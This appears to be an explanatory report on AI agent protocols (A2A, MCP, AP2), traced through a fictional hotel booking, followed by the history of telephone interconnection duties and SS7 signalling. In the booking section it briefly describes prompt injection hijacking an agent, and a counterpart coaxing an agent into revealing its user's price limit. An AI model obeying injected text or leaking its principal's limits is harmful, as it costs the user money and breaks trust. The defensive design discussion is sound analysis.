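# Should protocols between deployed AI agents be standardized and open to inspection?

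## How do AI agents deal with each other, and what could be opened?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as ordering or paying, for a person or organisation with limited supervision. When a shopper's agent deals with a shop's agent, the two usually come from different companies, so they need a protocol, which is an agreed set of message formats and rules for communicating. Companies that sell agents wrote most of the protocols now in use. Governments dealt with a similar arrangement in the telephone network. They ordered rival carriers to connect, required the interfaces between networks to be published, and made carriers build in access for wiretaps. Whether any of those rules would suit agents depends first on what agents send each other.

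Three protocols matter most for a purchase. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, carries messages between agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic started, connects an agent to the data and software it uses. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from Google, carries proof that a person authorised a purchase. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, now hosts A2A and MCP, and Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, a standards group for online authentication.

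The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that by April 2026 more than 150 organisations supported A2A, up from about 50 a year earlier, and more than 60 in payments and finance supported AP2. The foundation hosts A2A and has an interest in its success. It reported working deployments in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but listed none in consumer shopping. The figures count supporters and don't measure how many purchases agents actually make.

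### A hotel booking from start to finish

Suppose Marta wants a double room in Lisbon for the night of 12 March and tells her agent to pay no more than 150 euros. A fictional hotel, the Aurora, sells its rooms through an agent that it has told to start at 165 euros and never go below 130.

Marta's agent first has to find the hotel's. Under A2A, a firm that runs an agent publishes an Agent Card, a short file that describes the agent. In simplified form (real messages have many more fields), the hotel's card might read:

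```
Agent Card
  name:       Hotel Aurora booking agent
  skills:     quote a room; book a room
  reach at:   [address], A2A version 1.0
  log-in:     required
  signature:  hotel's domain
```

The card sits at a fixed place on the firm's web domain, so an agent that knows the domain can fetch it directly. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for software developers, advises firms to keep the card public even when the agent requires a log-in, because new clients cannot discover a password-protected card. The hotel may also keep a fuller card for logged-in clients, with skills (such as corporate rates) that the public version omits. A2A does not by itself show Marta's agent which hotels exist, so the agent also needs a search service or a registry of cards. In April, the Linux Foundation's plans still included work to bring the competing registry efforts together. Whoever runs the registry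 will have some influence over which hotels agents find.

A client can use the card's signature to confirm that the card came from the domain it claims, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, an open-source project on agent identity and discovery that began at Cisco. Signing is optional. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference for version 1 of the protocol, marks the name, description, skills and interfaces as required, but not the signature. A valid signature confirms only where the card came from, so the hotel could still have exaggerated what its agent can do or what its rooms are like.

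Marta's agent reads the cards of several hotels and picks three with a suitable room. Before it bargains it needs her authority to buy, and here AP2 comes in. A mandate, in AP2, is a digitally signed statement of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant receives it. The payment mandate covers what the agent may pay, and the payment companies receive it. Marta will be away when the deal closes, so she signs both in a conditional form, which sets limits and leaves the final purchase blank. (AP2's own word for this form is "open", which has nothing to do with openness in the policy sense.)

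```
Conditional checkout mandate
  sellers:     Hotel Aurora; [hidden]; [hidden]
  item:        double room, night of 12 March
  agent key:   K7...
  expires:     18:00 today

Conditional payment mandate
  maximum:     15000 (cents), EUR
  agent key:   K7...
  linked to:   the checkout mandate above
```

Marta signs on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary software with no language model. There she reads the terms and confirms them, for instance with a face scan. AP2 also allows the company behind the agent to sign with its own key once it has her consent. A hotel or bank then has only that company's word that Marta agreed, which is weaker evidence than a signature from her own key.

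The limits AP2 defines so far work better for a specific product than for a vague request. A checkout mandate can list acceptable items by their identifiers, so the agent had to draw up a shortlist first. If the hotel doubts that its room is what Marta meant, it can ask her to confirm the purchase.

With its authority in place, the agent writes to the hotel over A2A:

```
A2A message
  from:   client agent
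  text:   Double room, night of 12 March. What is your best rate?
```

Marta's 150-euro limit does not appear. A2A neither requires an agent to disclose its limit nor prevents it from doing so. A badly built agent could reveal the figure in its first sentence, or a clever counterpart could persuade an agent to reveal it.

The hotel's system may answer at once with a plain message. For longer work it opens a task, A2A's unit of work, which has its own identifier and state. A task starts as submitted, then becomes working. It can pause if the hotel's system needs more input or the client has to authenticate. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The client can follow these changes by asking at intervals, keeping a connection open, or giving the hotel's system an address to notify.

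To quote a price, the hotel's agent has to consult the reservation system, and this is MCP's part of the work.

```
MCP tool call
  tool:        room_rates
  date:        12 March
  room type:   double
```

An MCP server in front of the hotel's reservation system lists the available tools. The language model inside the hotel's agent decides when to call one, and the client software between them can approve or block the call. The reply, which includes the number of empty rooms, stays inside the hotel. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes MCP, which covers how an agent calls a capability, from A2A, which covers how one agent asks another to do work. It adds that a tool's description does not guarantee that a given call is authorised or safe, so the hotel still needs its own controls. A hotel could also offer its booking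 system to outside agents as an MCP tool instead of using a sales agent. Marta's agent could then look up prices but not negotiate them.

The Hotel Aurora does have a sales agent, and it replies by pausing the task:

```
A2A task update
  task:      t-81
  state:     input required
  message:   165 euros, breakfast included.
```

"Input required" means that nothing further happens until the client sends another message. Marta's agent sends one with the same task number:

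```
A2A message
  task:   t-81
  text:   Without breakfast, would you accept 125?
```

After some rounds, the two agents settle on 140 euros without breakfast. The task has to stay open until then, because under the A2A specification a task that has ended accepts no more messages. If the hotel had marked its first quotation as a completed task, any counteroffer would have needed a new task, linked to the old one by a shared context ID.

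A2A standardizes how agents exchange messages during this haggling, but not what the messages contain. The core protocol has no message type for an offer, a counteroffer or an acceptance. Agents send text, files and structured data in the same general-purpose "parts". The hotel trade could define such types as an extension, which agents could list on their cards. Without one, even someone who knew A2A perfectly would struggle to write a program that detected when the hotel had committed itself.

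AP2 does fix that moment. The hotel has to sign the final terms, and its signature signals that it will honour them:

```
Signed checkout
  seller:      Hotel Aurora
  item:        double room, night of 12 March
  total:       14000 (cents), EUR
  signature:   hotel
```

AP2 leaves catalogues and baskets to a separate commerce protocol, and its designers built it to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in particular. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates* extension, a business lists its support for mandates in a public profile, and the feature switches on only when the buyer's platform also supports it.

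Marta's agent now turns her conditional mandates into final ones. It fills in the purchase and signs with its own key, the one that her conditional mandates name. The final payment mandate looks like this:

```
Final payment mandate
  payee:         Hotel Aurora
  amount:        14000 (cents), EUR
  transaction:   9f3c...
  signature:     agent key K7
```

The transaction number ties the documents together. It is a hash, a short code that is computed from a document and changes if anything in the document changes. Both final mandates contain the hash of the checkout that the hotel signed, so the approval of the room and the approval of the payment refer to the same basket at the same price. If the hotel altered the price by one cent after signing, the hash would no longer match and the checks would fail. Marta's conditional payment mandate contains the hash of her signed conditional checkout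 mandate, which ties her spending limit to her shopping instruction. Each final mandate also contains a hash of the conditional mandate it is based on. The final checkout mandate includes the hotel's signed checkout in full, so that, in UCP's version, the buyer's signature covers the hotel's.

Marta's agent then sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds her card details, such as a bank or a digital wallet. The provider checks that 140 euros is within the limit and issues a payment token for this purchase. The agent sends the token to the hotel with the checkout mandates. The hotel checks that the room and the seller are on Marta's list and that the hash matches its own latest offer. Its payment processor checks the token and takes the money. The processor and the hotel each return a signed receipt. The hotel's agent marks the A2A task as completed and attaches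 the booking confirmation as an artifact, A2A's term for the result of a task.

If Marta had been at her screen, she would have approved the final basket herself, and the conditional mandates would have been unnecessary. Version 0.2 does not cover the case where her agent hands the job and her authority to a specialist travel agent.

AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can yet reliably prevent prompt injection, in which outside text hijacks an agent's instructions. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker and requires the checks to run in ordinary deterministic code. This limits the damage, so a hijacked agent cannot pay 400 euros. It might still book two of the three hotels. The rules forbid it to reuse a conditional mandate unless the first attempt has failed, but payment companies are allowed, not required, to refuse a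 second payment. The checks also don't protect against a poor bargain. If the hotel's agent had talked Marta's into paying 149 euros for a room it would have sold for 130, every signature and hash would still be valid.

### What each side sees and keeps

| Party | What it receives | What the design keeps from it |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's agent | The hotel's card and messages, the signed checkout, both receipts | The hotel's instructions, its lowest price, its number of empty rooms |
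| Hotel Aurora | The agent's messages, the checkout mandates, the payment token | Marta's instructions and price limit, the other two hotels on her list |
| Credential provider, card network and payment processor | The payment mandates, with payee, amount and price limit | The room, the date, the bargaining |

By design, neither agent sends the other its instructions, price limit or reasoning. One of A2A's guiding principles is "opaque execution", which means that agents work together using the abilities they declare and the messages they exchange, and need not share their plans, memory or tools. Ghumare attributes much of the rest of the protocol to this principle, because a client that cannot look inside the other agent needs a card, a task number and a set of states to go by. Companies have obvious reasons to like the arrangement, and in a negotiation it protects both sides. A hotel that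 could read Marta's limit would have little reason to accept less than 150 euros, and a customer who could read the hotel's would offer 130. But Xiong and colleagues point out that the same opacity makes it harder to find faults, verify what an agent did and decide who is liable. They expect serious commercial use to need fuller records than A2A itself guarantees.

AP2 hides Marta's shortlist through selective disclosure. Her checkout mandate holds a separate hash for each hotel, and the agent reveals only the entry for the hotel it is dealing with. The Aurora can confirm that it is on the list without learning which other hotels are on it. The Aurora could still count the hidden entries, so the trusted surface may add decoys.

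Marta's price limit is less safe. In AP2's worked example of an autonomous purchase, the token contains the payment mandates and passes through the merchant, here the hotel, on its way to the payment processor. The way the credential provider builds the token determines whether the hotel can read the mandates. AP2 also lets one company play several roles, and a hotel that processed its own payments would see the 150-euro limit. The two sides would already have agreed on a price by then, so the disclosure would hurt Marta on her next booking rather than this one.

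Each side can keep everything it sent and received. The hotel's system holds the history of the A2A task, and the specification lets the hotel decide how much of it to return on request and when to delete it. For disputes, AP2 sets out how to combine the mandates and receipts as evidence of what Marta authorised, what the hotel offered and what they exchanged. It doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records or how a claimant would obtain them. The mandates also start from the finished basket, so they omit the offers of 165 and 125 euros. The company that runs Marta's agent can keep the most complete record, including her instruction, her limit, the messages to all three hotels and any working notes the agent produced. None of the three protocols requires the company to delete them.

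### Interoperability and network effects

One argument for interoperability, the ability of systems from different makers to work together, is that it reduces the number of connections people have to build. If *n* makers of customer agents each want to reach *m* hotels, and every pair needs its own connection, somebody has to build *n* × *m* connections. With a common protocol, each party implements it once, which makes *n* + *m* implementations. Five agent makers and a thousand hotels would need 5,000 connections without a common protocol, but only 1,005 implementations with one. Xiong and colleagues describe MCP as an answer to the same problem between language models and tools.

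Interoperability also changes who benefits from growth. A network effect is the benefit each user gets when more people use the same network or a connected one. When one more hotel adopts A2A, every customer whose agent uses A2A gains a possible seller, and the hotel gains all those possible customers. If a single firm owns the network, this effect shields it from competition. Hotels join to reach the firm's customers, who stay because the hotels are there, so a newcomer with a better agent has nobody to trade with. If the networks connect, the newcomer's customers can reach the same hotels from the first day.

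AP2's documentation predicts that without a common protocol, large retailers and payment providers would build closed systems. Users' agents would then work at only some shops, and small merchants would bear the cost of supporting several systems. The prediction comes from people promoting a protocol and includes no figures. The incentive behind it is still plausible, because a retailer large enough to make others adapt to its own system has less need for a common one.

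Two agents that use the same protocol may still be unable to work together. A client built for version 0.3 of A2A gets an error from an agent that offers only version 1.0, which the project froze in March 2026. Only that agent's operator can fix this, by also offering version 0.3. Differences in optional features cause similar failures. A hotel whose software fully follows the specification can still turn Marta's agent away, because the protocol allows an agent to reject a task.

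### Four meanings of "open"

Google has called A2A an open protocol since its launch. In *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025) used "open" to mean that they were releasing it as open source and inviting others to contribute. A competition authority, an auditor and a police force would each mean something different by the word. It can refer to at least four separate arrangements, and the Hotel Aurora could operate under any one of them without the other three.

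A published specification is a description of a protocol that anyone may read and implement. A2A, MCP and AP2 all have one. If the hotel built its agent exactly to the A2A specification, the agent could still take bookings only from one large travel platform's agent, reject all others, including Marta's, and delete every message at midnight. If the law also gave the authorities no right to its communications, the agent would be open only in the sense that its protocol is published.

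A duty to connect is a legal obligation to accept traffic, equipment or agents from other firms on stated terms. A legislature could require the hotel to deal with any agent that passes a security check and pays on time. The hotel could comply while keeping its protocol private, by giving the specification to each approved firm under a confidentiality agreement. Marta's agent would get its room, but outsiders could not read the specification and the hotel could go on deleting its messages. The duty would not give officials access to those messages either.

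An audit record is an account of what agents said, agreed and did, kept so that somebody can check it later. The hotel could keep one even if it used a secret protocol and traded with a single partner. It might save every offer its agent makes to find out whether the agent gives away too much. Only its own accountant might have the right to see them. AP2's mandates and receipts would be a good record of the final deal, if somebody keeps them, but they would show little about how the two agents reached it.

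Official access is the power of a regulator, court or police force to obtain communications or records. A court could order the hotel to copy Marta's messages to the police as they arrive. A telephone company's ability to deliver a target's communications to the authorities under legal order is called lawful intercept. The order would work even if the hotel used a secret protocol, had a single trading partner and stored nothing. If the authorities can only demand existing records, they can get only what the hotel kept.

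The four also differ in whom they expose. Publishing a specification shows how messages are formatted and reveals nothing about Marta. A duty to connect mainly affects the hotel, which has to let in agents it did not choose. Audit records and official access can expose what Marta's agent wrote, what she bought and possibly where she will be sleeping on 12 March. Even a complete record of the messages would leave out the two price limits and the reasons for each offer, since neither agent sent them. An investigator who wanted to know why the hotel's agent opened at 165 euros would have to look inside the hotel's own system, which A2A leaves private.

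## What happened when telephone companies had to connect to rivals?

The duty to connect, one of the four kinds of openness, has a long record in telephone law. For most of the twentieth century, one American company decided what its customers could plug into the telephone network and which other networks they could reach through it, much as the Hotel Aurora can decide whose agents it serves. Courts, regulators and Congress took those decisions away from it in stages between 1956 and 1996. Some of the duties they imposed cost little and lasted, but another kept the industry in court for most of a decade.

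AT&T and its subsidiaries made up the Bell System. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) report in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* that in the 1970s the group employed about a million people and provided more than 85% of local telephone service and 85% of long-distance service. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, had 82% of the equipment market.

AT&T grew large partly because of a network effect. *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy* (Nuechterlein and Shelanski, 2025) gives the example of a Midwestern city in 1900, where a new customer would usually have preferred a company with 80% of the lines to an unconnected rival with 20%.

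AT&T connected only with telephone companies that posed no threat to it. *Interconnection policy and technological progress* (Brock, 2006) traces the first interconnection requirement to a 1913 antitrust settlement. The Communications Act of 1934 then allowed a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to order carriers to connect after a hearing. At the time, this meant linking companies that served separate areas. Nobody had yet used the law to make AT&T carry a competitor's calls or accept a competitor's equipment.

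### Attaching a device to the line

The first successful challenge came from the maker of the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic funnel that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not hear the caller. AT&T's tariff (the terms of service it filed with the regulator) barred customers from attaching any device "not furnished by the Telephone Company". When a Bell company found a Hush-A-Phone, it told the customer to remove it and could cut off the line. AT&T had little money at stake. Tran, in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, puts the number in use in 1950 at about 40,000, compared with more than 35 million Bell telephones.

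The manufacturer complained to the FCC in December 1948. The FCC held hearings in January 1950 and gave its final ruling in December 1955. It accepted that the device offered some privacy and did no physical damage to the network, but it upheld the ban because the funnel made speech slightly harder to understand, which it counted as a harm to the public. A federal appeals court reversed the ruling in November 1956. The judges pointed out that a caller could get the same result by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that either way only the two people on the call would notice. They held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

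The court left open who would decide what was detrimental. In 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to allow any device that did not injure its employees, its equipment or other people's service. AT&T rewrote its tariff as narrowly as it could. It still banned everything that made an electrical connection and expected the makers of other devices to prove them harmless.

The new tariff covered the Carterfone, Thomas Carter's device for linking an ordinary telephone to a two-way radio. Carter sold 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, while Bell companies cut off customers they caught using one. He sued under antitrust law, and the court referred the question of the tariff to the FCC. In June 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T could not ban devices that did not harm the network, and that the ban had been unlawful from the start.

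Almost twenty years had passed since the Hush-A-Phone complaint, and the FCC had caused some of the delay. Bernard Strassburg, who ran its telephone bureau from 1963, later described "a symbiotic relationship" in which the FCC protected AT&T from rivals as long as the company served the public interest. History of Computer Communications' *Computer Inquiry I and the Carterfone* quotes the remark and notes that Strassburg had reason to be satisfied, since interstate call prices had been falling steadily.

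Even after Carterfone, AT&T kept a good deal of control. It let customers connect their own equipment, including rivals' telephones, but only through a protective coupler that they had to get from AT&T. Mark Jamison, an economist who edited *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, Hundt and colleagues, 2026), writes that AT&T made the couplers expensive and hard to obtain.

The FCC removed this obstacle by replacing AT&T's permission with a published technical test. Part 68 of its rules, adopted in 1975 and widened in 1976, defined four kinds of harm to the network: electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the company's equipment, faults in its billing machinery, and worse service for other users. The rules translated these into measurable limits, such as limits on voltage and signal strength. A manufacturer tested its product against the limits, sent the results to the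 FCC and received a registration number. Customers could then plug the product in without a coupler. Lawrence, in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, adds that the shift in policy also led to a standard telephone jack, the RJ-11, so manufacturers knew the shape of the socket as well as the electrical limits.

Britain also gave approval to an independent body to carry out. In June 1982, a minister told Parliament that a British Approvals Board for Telecommunications now existed and that a new testing laboratory would open in July (Hansard, 1982).

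### Did the attachment rules bring in competitors?

The number of firms making telephone equipment nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, attributes this growth to the change in policy. But the period began a year before Carterfone and ended three years before Part 68, so Part 68's published test cannot have caused the growth. Many of the new firms entered while AT&T still insisted on couplers.

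Cheaper electronics are another likely cause of the growth in the number of firms. Brock argues that a dramatic fall in component prices made specialised telephone equipment cheaper to produce than what AT&T charged for it, which gave entrepreneurs a reason to enter the market. But few of them could have sold much while customers risked losing their telephone service for connecting it. The technology and the legal right to connect probably both mattered, but the number of firms doesn't show how much each contributed.

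Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, told a US Senate subcommittee that Carterfone created the conditions for the answering machine, the fax machine and the modem. The answering machine already existed, so Lawrence goes too far in calling all three entirely new inventions to which the rules led. Watzinger and Schnitzer recount that Clarence Hickman developed one at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, in 1934. AT&T kept it secret because managers feared that people would make fewer calls if somebody might record them, so customers had to wait for a seller with no call revenue to protect.

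A second episode from the same years suggests that access to AT&T's technology was of limited use without access to its network. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents for free. Lawrence cites research that found innovation then increased in other industries, but not in telecommunications. Rivals could now lawfully copy Bell inventions but still had no right to attach the products to Bell lines.

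### Connecting a competing network

A rival long-distance company needed more from AT&T than a socket to plug equipment into. In 1959 the FCC decided there was enough microwave spectrum for businesses to build private radio links, and in 1969 it allowed a new company, MCI, to run such a link between Chicago and St. Louis and lease capacity on it by the month. MCI later began leasing by the hour, and in 1975 it launched Execunet, which charged by the minute and was essentially an ordinary long-distance service.

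Unlike the earliest private microwave systems, Execunet needed a connection to the public network because MCI had no wires to people's homes. A call from Chicago to St. Louis had to begin and end on Bell companies' local lines. Nuechterlein and Shelanski observe that if AT&T had been free to refuse this connection, MCI's customers could have called only one another.

AT&T filed objections, denied some connections and delayed others. The FCC did not always side with MCI. It ruled against MCI's Execunet service, but a federal appeals court overturned that ruling in 1977 and made clear the following year that AT&T had to provide the connections. Brock attributes much of the delay to the wording of the 1934 Act, which let the FCC order a connection only after a hearing. As a result, the parties argued for years over each new kind of request.

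Competition seems to have made AT&T more efficient. *Competition and productivity growth*, a study of the US telephone industry, compared AT&T's long-distance business, which faced a growing number of rivals, with eight local telephone monopolies. Efficiency improved markedly faster in the long-distance business. Long-distance transmission may also have benefited more from new technology than local wiring did, in which case competition would explain only part of the gap.

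### Breaking up the company

By the 1970s the Justice Department had concluded that orders to connect were not enough. It sued AT&T in 1974, alleging that the company had kept rival long-distance carriers off its local networks, refused to connect other makers' equipment, and steered its local companies' purchases to Western Electric. AT&T settled in January 1982. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its local companies, which became seven regional firms known as the Baby Bells, and kept its long-distance and manufacturing businesses.

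The settlement required the Baby Bells to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks and barred them from making equipment. It also changed their incentives. Before 1984, a Bell company that turned MCI away was protecting its parent's long-distance revenue. After 1984, it had no such revenue to protect and could buy equipment from whichever manufacturer offered the best deal.

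The local Bell companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58% in 1986. Watzinger and Schnitzer, who take these figures from Olley and Pakes, also report that the number of companies making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

About six years after the break-up, Sirbu, Greenwald and colleagues reported in *Advances in Network Technology* that the price of large telephone switches, which route calls inside an exchange, had fallen from $400–500 per line to $100–200. AT&T had supplied almost all of these switches, but by then it was competing intensely with the Canadian firm Northern Telecom, and the two shared more than 90% of sales to the Baby Bells.

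Sirbu and colleagues also warn against attributing too much to the break-up. Industry laboratories were already working on nearly all the technologies that telephone companies installed after 1984, and AT&T had spent more than a billion dollars on its own digital switch by 1983. Cheaper digital components would have reduced prices in any case. The timing also favoured Northern Telecom. The Baby Bells had to invest heavily to provide equal access, and many found it cheaper to replace an old exchange than to adapt it, so they were placing large orders just as they became free to choose a supplier. If the break-up had come seven or eight years later, they would already have placed most of those orders, probably with Western Electric.

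The fall from 92% to 58% is therefore better evidence about separate ownership than about a duty to connect, because Western Electric lost its captive buyers. A company that has to connect to rivals but still owns a business that competes with them has a continuing reason to connect them badly.

Watzinger and Schnitzer tried to isolate the break-up's effect on innovation by comparing technical categories in which Bell had regularly obtained patents before the lawsuit with neighbouring categories in which it had not. Patenting trends in the two groups were similar until 1982. From then until 1990, US inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than would be expected from the comparison group, with a plausible range of 7% to 31%. Firms that already held patents accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase, so the break-up seems to have helped existing companies more than newcomers.

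AT&T and the other successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the researchers estimate an intact Bell System would have. That shortfall equals about 24% of Bell's yearly average from 1970 to 1981. But the companies filed more patents that later inventors cited heavily. The estimate for an intact Bell is the less secure part of the study because it combines the records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, and the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement.

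Olley and Pakes (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, studied individual factories and found that the industry's productivity grew faster after deregulation because productive plants expanded while unproductive ones shrank or closed. The average factory did not improve any faster than before. Consumers may gain from this kind of improvement, but it harms people who worked in the plants that closed.

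The break-up caused other problems. Sirbu and colleagues think the industry probably took two years longer to agree on how customers' equipment should connect to the new digital lines because no single company set the standards. The settlement also barred the Baby Bells from long-distance service and "information services", and a single federal judge, Harold Greene, had to decide on exceptions. Jamison reports that the companies filed thousands of requests and that the court became, in effect, a slow regulator.

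### The three duties in the 1996 Act

Local service remained a monopoly almost everywhere. New companies had run lines to large office buildings in Manhattan, but in the suburbs no entrant could expect enough customers to pay for digging up the streets. Congress tried to change this with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which let the Baby Bells enter the long-distance business in exchange for opening their local networks. The Act imposed three duties that people often discuss together, although they dealt with different problems and had very different results.

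Local telephone companies had to exchange calls with new competitors, which extended to local service the right to connect that MCI had won in long distance. The price of connecting mattered as much as the duty to connect. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC from 1993 to 1997, recalls in his chapter of the 2026 volume that the agency set the charge for completing a mobile call on a landline at about a tenth of a cent a minute. Hardly anyone had a digital mobile phone at the time, but the low charge meant that a mobile company with few customers could let them call nearly every household in the country at almost no cost to the company. Hundt adds that Europe charged more to protect its landline companies and that its mobile networks grew more slowly as a result. The second claim is doubtful, since by 2000 Britain, Italy and Finland all had far more mobile subscriptions per person than the United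 States.

High connection charges could also hurt the companies that set them. When two telephone companies exchanged calls, the one whose customers placed more calls paid the other. The Bells had set this charge well above their costs. Then dial-up internet providers appeared. Their lines received calls all day and placed none, so the Bells ended up paying. They later lowered the charge.

Customers gained the right to keep their telephone number when they changed companies, and later to move it between landline and mobile service. Previously, customers who switched could still call everyone they knew, but had to give them all a new number. The change required carriers to upgrade their networks, because a number no longer identified the company that served it.

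**Leasing parts of the network.** Connection did not help an entrant that couldn't afford to run wires to people's homes. Congress therefore let entrants lease parts of the existing network, such as the line to a house or capacity on a switch, at prices that regulators based on the incumbent's costs. Under the FCC's broad reading of the law, a competitor could lease everything it needed and sell local service without building anything. Leasing was meant to let entrants share the incumbent's economies of scale, the savings from spreading a network's cost over millions of customers.

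### Why leasing is the disputed part

Nuechterlein and Shelanski worked at the FCC while it was drafting the leasing rules, and they now think the rules went too far. They think mandatory connection was clearly right for the old telephone network, and that the benefits of number portability far outweighed its modest costs. But they say leasing produced years of litigation and very little real competition.

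Critics of mandatory sharing argue that an incumbent had less reason to improve a network it would have to share at a regulated price, and that an entrant that could lease a network had less reason to build one. They add that entrants could profit by reselling the incumbent's service without offering anything new. Jamison, who shares this view, describes firms that grew quickly on leased lines and then disappeared.

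The other complaint is that the rules were hard to write. The FCC issued broad versions in 1996, 1999 and 2003, and courts repeatedly found that it had not justified how much it made the incumbents share. Hundt and his critics both cite the Supreme Court's 1999 decision in their favour. The Court upheld the FCC's authority to set the method for calculating prices, which Hundt counts as vindication, but it rejected the FCC's reasoning about which parts of their networks the incumbents had to lease to rivals.

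Meanwhile, mobile and cable companies took the Bells' customers using their own networks. Nearly every American household had a landline in 1996, and only about a quarter have one today. Nuechterlein and Shelanski take this as evidence that Congress was wrong to think sharing was the only route to local competition. It is good evidence about where lasting competition came from, but much weaker evidence about whether leasing lowered people's bills before mobile phones could replace landlines.

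Hundt defends the FCC's rules as giving newcomers a fair start, but he concedes that local and long-distance companies did not take large shares of each other's markets, which was one of the Act's specific aims. He argues that the Act helped internet providers in a less obvious way. The Baby Bells badly wanted permission to offer long-distance service, and they knew the FCC would refuse if they obstructed the internet. So they did not fight the agency's decision to let people dial an internet provider over a local line without an extra charge, and as many as 5,000 local providers sprang up. Hundt is defending his own record, but his explanation is plausible because the Bells owned the lines that all those providers depended on.

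Some of the Act's defenders blame the mergers that followed it. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) praises Congress for focusing on the chokepoints that incumbents controlled, without trying to predict technology, but concludes that "scale won" as companies merged and much of the old AT&T came back together. Hundt says the FCC urged the Justice Department to limit mergers among the Baby Bells but could not persuade it. Mergers may well explain why the regional companies did not become serious rivals to one another. They don't explain as well why firms that leased lines failed, because those firms would have faced a dominant local company whether or not it had merged.

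Ramzanali defends an older, less demanding kind of duty. The telegraph company that Samuel Morse set up in 1846 had to serve customers in the order they came, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station", and in 1879 Connecticut extended its telegraph law to telephones by inserting the words "or telephone". Such a rule requires a company to treat similar customers alike, but not to lease its network to a competitor at cost, so someone can support it and still accept most of what Nuechterlein and Shelanski say about 1996.

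John Mayo, an economist who also contributed to the 2026 volume, points to lower prices, much greater use and more than $2 trillion of private investment since the Act. He acknowledges that the internet and mobile phones arrived at the same time, which makes it hard to say how much the Act contributed. For the same reason, it is hard to say how much the Act caused the failures of the period.

### When a duty to connect worked

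The more successful duties had four conditions in their favour, though not all to the same degree. The most basic was a bottleneck, something rivals needed and could not realistically go around. MCI could build a microwave link between two cities but could not wire every house in them. Nuechterlein and Shelanski think the case for a duty is weaker where customers can easily use several services at once, which almost nobody did with telephone lines in 1900. Their example is AOL's instant-messaging service. In 2001 the FCC required AOL, as a condition of a merger, to make part of the service work with competing ones. It dropped the requirement in 2003 after finding that many people already used more than one service. Nuechterlein and Shelanski add that people may not switch even when they have alternatives, as Google's long dominance in search shows.

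A stable interface also helped. The electrical limits in Part 68 and the shape of the jack gave manufacturers a fixed target, and a telephone company could redesign everything behind the socket without making its customers' telephones useless. The leasing rules, by contrast, applied far inside the network. The Supreme Court remarked in 2004 that the leased elements existed "only deep within the bowels" of the network, and that companies had to design new systems just to give rivals access. Even a good interface can become outdated. Brock warns that no mechanism automatically adjusts connection rules when technology changes, and that dominant firms can be expected to resist extending them.

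Somebody also had to judge whether a connection was safe, and in the attachment cases that was AT&T. It had a real interest in protecting its network from dangerous equipment, but it used the same argument against a plastic funnel, and later to make customers obtain its couplers. Part 68 still protected the network but ended AT&T's veto, because the FCC published the limits and any manufacturer could find out in advance whether its product would pass.

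The last condition was that compliance had to cost little compared with the benefit. Registering a telephone required a set of tests, and number portability required an upgrade that served every later customer who switched. Leasing required regulators to set prices for parts of a network that nobody had sold separately before, and then defend them in court. Equal access after the break-up is a harder case because it required the Baby Bells to invest very heavily. Much of that money went into digital exchanges they would have needed eventually, so the duty cost less than it first appeared.

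## What happened when telephone signalling was published?

Telephone networks set up, route and bill calls using control messages called signalling. A rival network has to send and understand these messages to exchange calls, while a telephone manufacturer only needs to know the shape of the jack and a few electrical limits. A standards body published the main signalling protocol in 1980, and American and European rules made carriers disclose how others could connect to their networks. Criminals and surveillance companies later used the same protocol to track people through their phones. The main protocols for AI agents are public too, so it matters whether publication was to blame for the tracking.

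### One call from Madrid to Lisbon

Engineers developed Signalling System No. 7 (SS7) in the 1970s, and the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union made it an international standard. SS7 sends commands as data over separate links, whereas earlier systems sent them as tones on the same line as the conversation.

Suppose Marta lives in Madrid and has just arrived in Lisbon, and her brother Luis calls her mobile from his landline. Before Luis dialled, when Marta switched on her phone at the airport, the Portuguese network detected her Spanish SIM card and sent a message to her operator's home location register, a database of which exchange is serving each customer. The register recorded the Portuguese exchange and sent back a list of the services she pays for.

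Luis's exchange now reserves a voice circuit to the next exchange and sends a message like this (simplified, as before):

```
Call set-up message
  called number:    Marta's mobile
  calling number:   Luis's landline
  circuit:          the line reserved for this call
```

The message travels from exchange to exchange until it reaches Marta's operator, which looks her up in the register. The register requests a temporary routing number from the exchange in Lisbon, and her operator uses it to extend the call to Portugal. The Lisbon exchange makes her phone ring and sends a message back, and Luis hears the ringing tone. When Marta answers, another message signals the exchanges to start charging. When Marta or Luis hangs up, a release message frees the circuits along the route.

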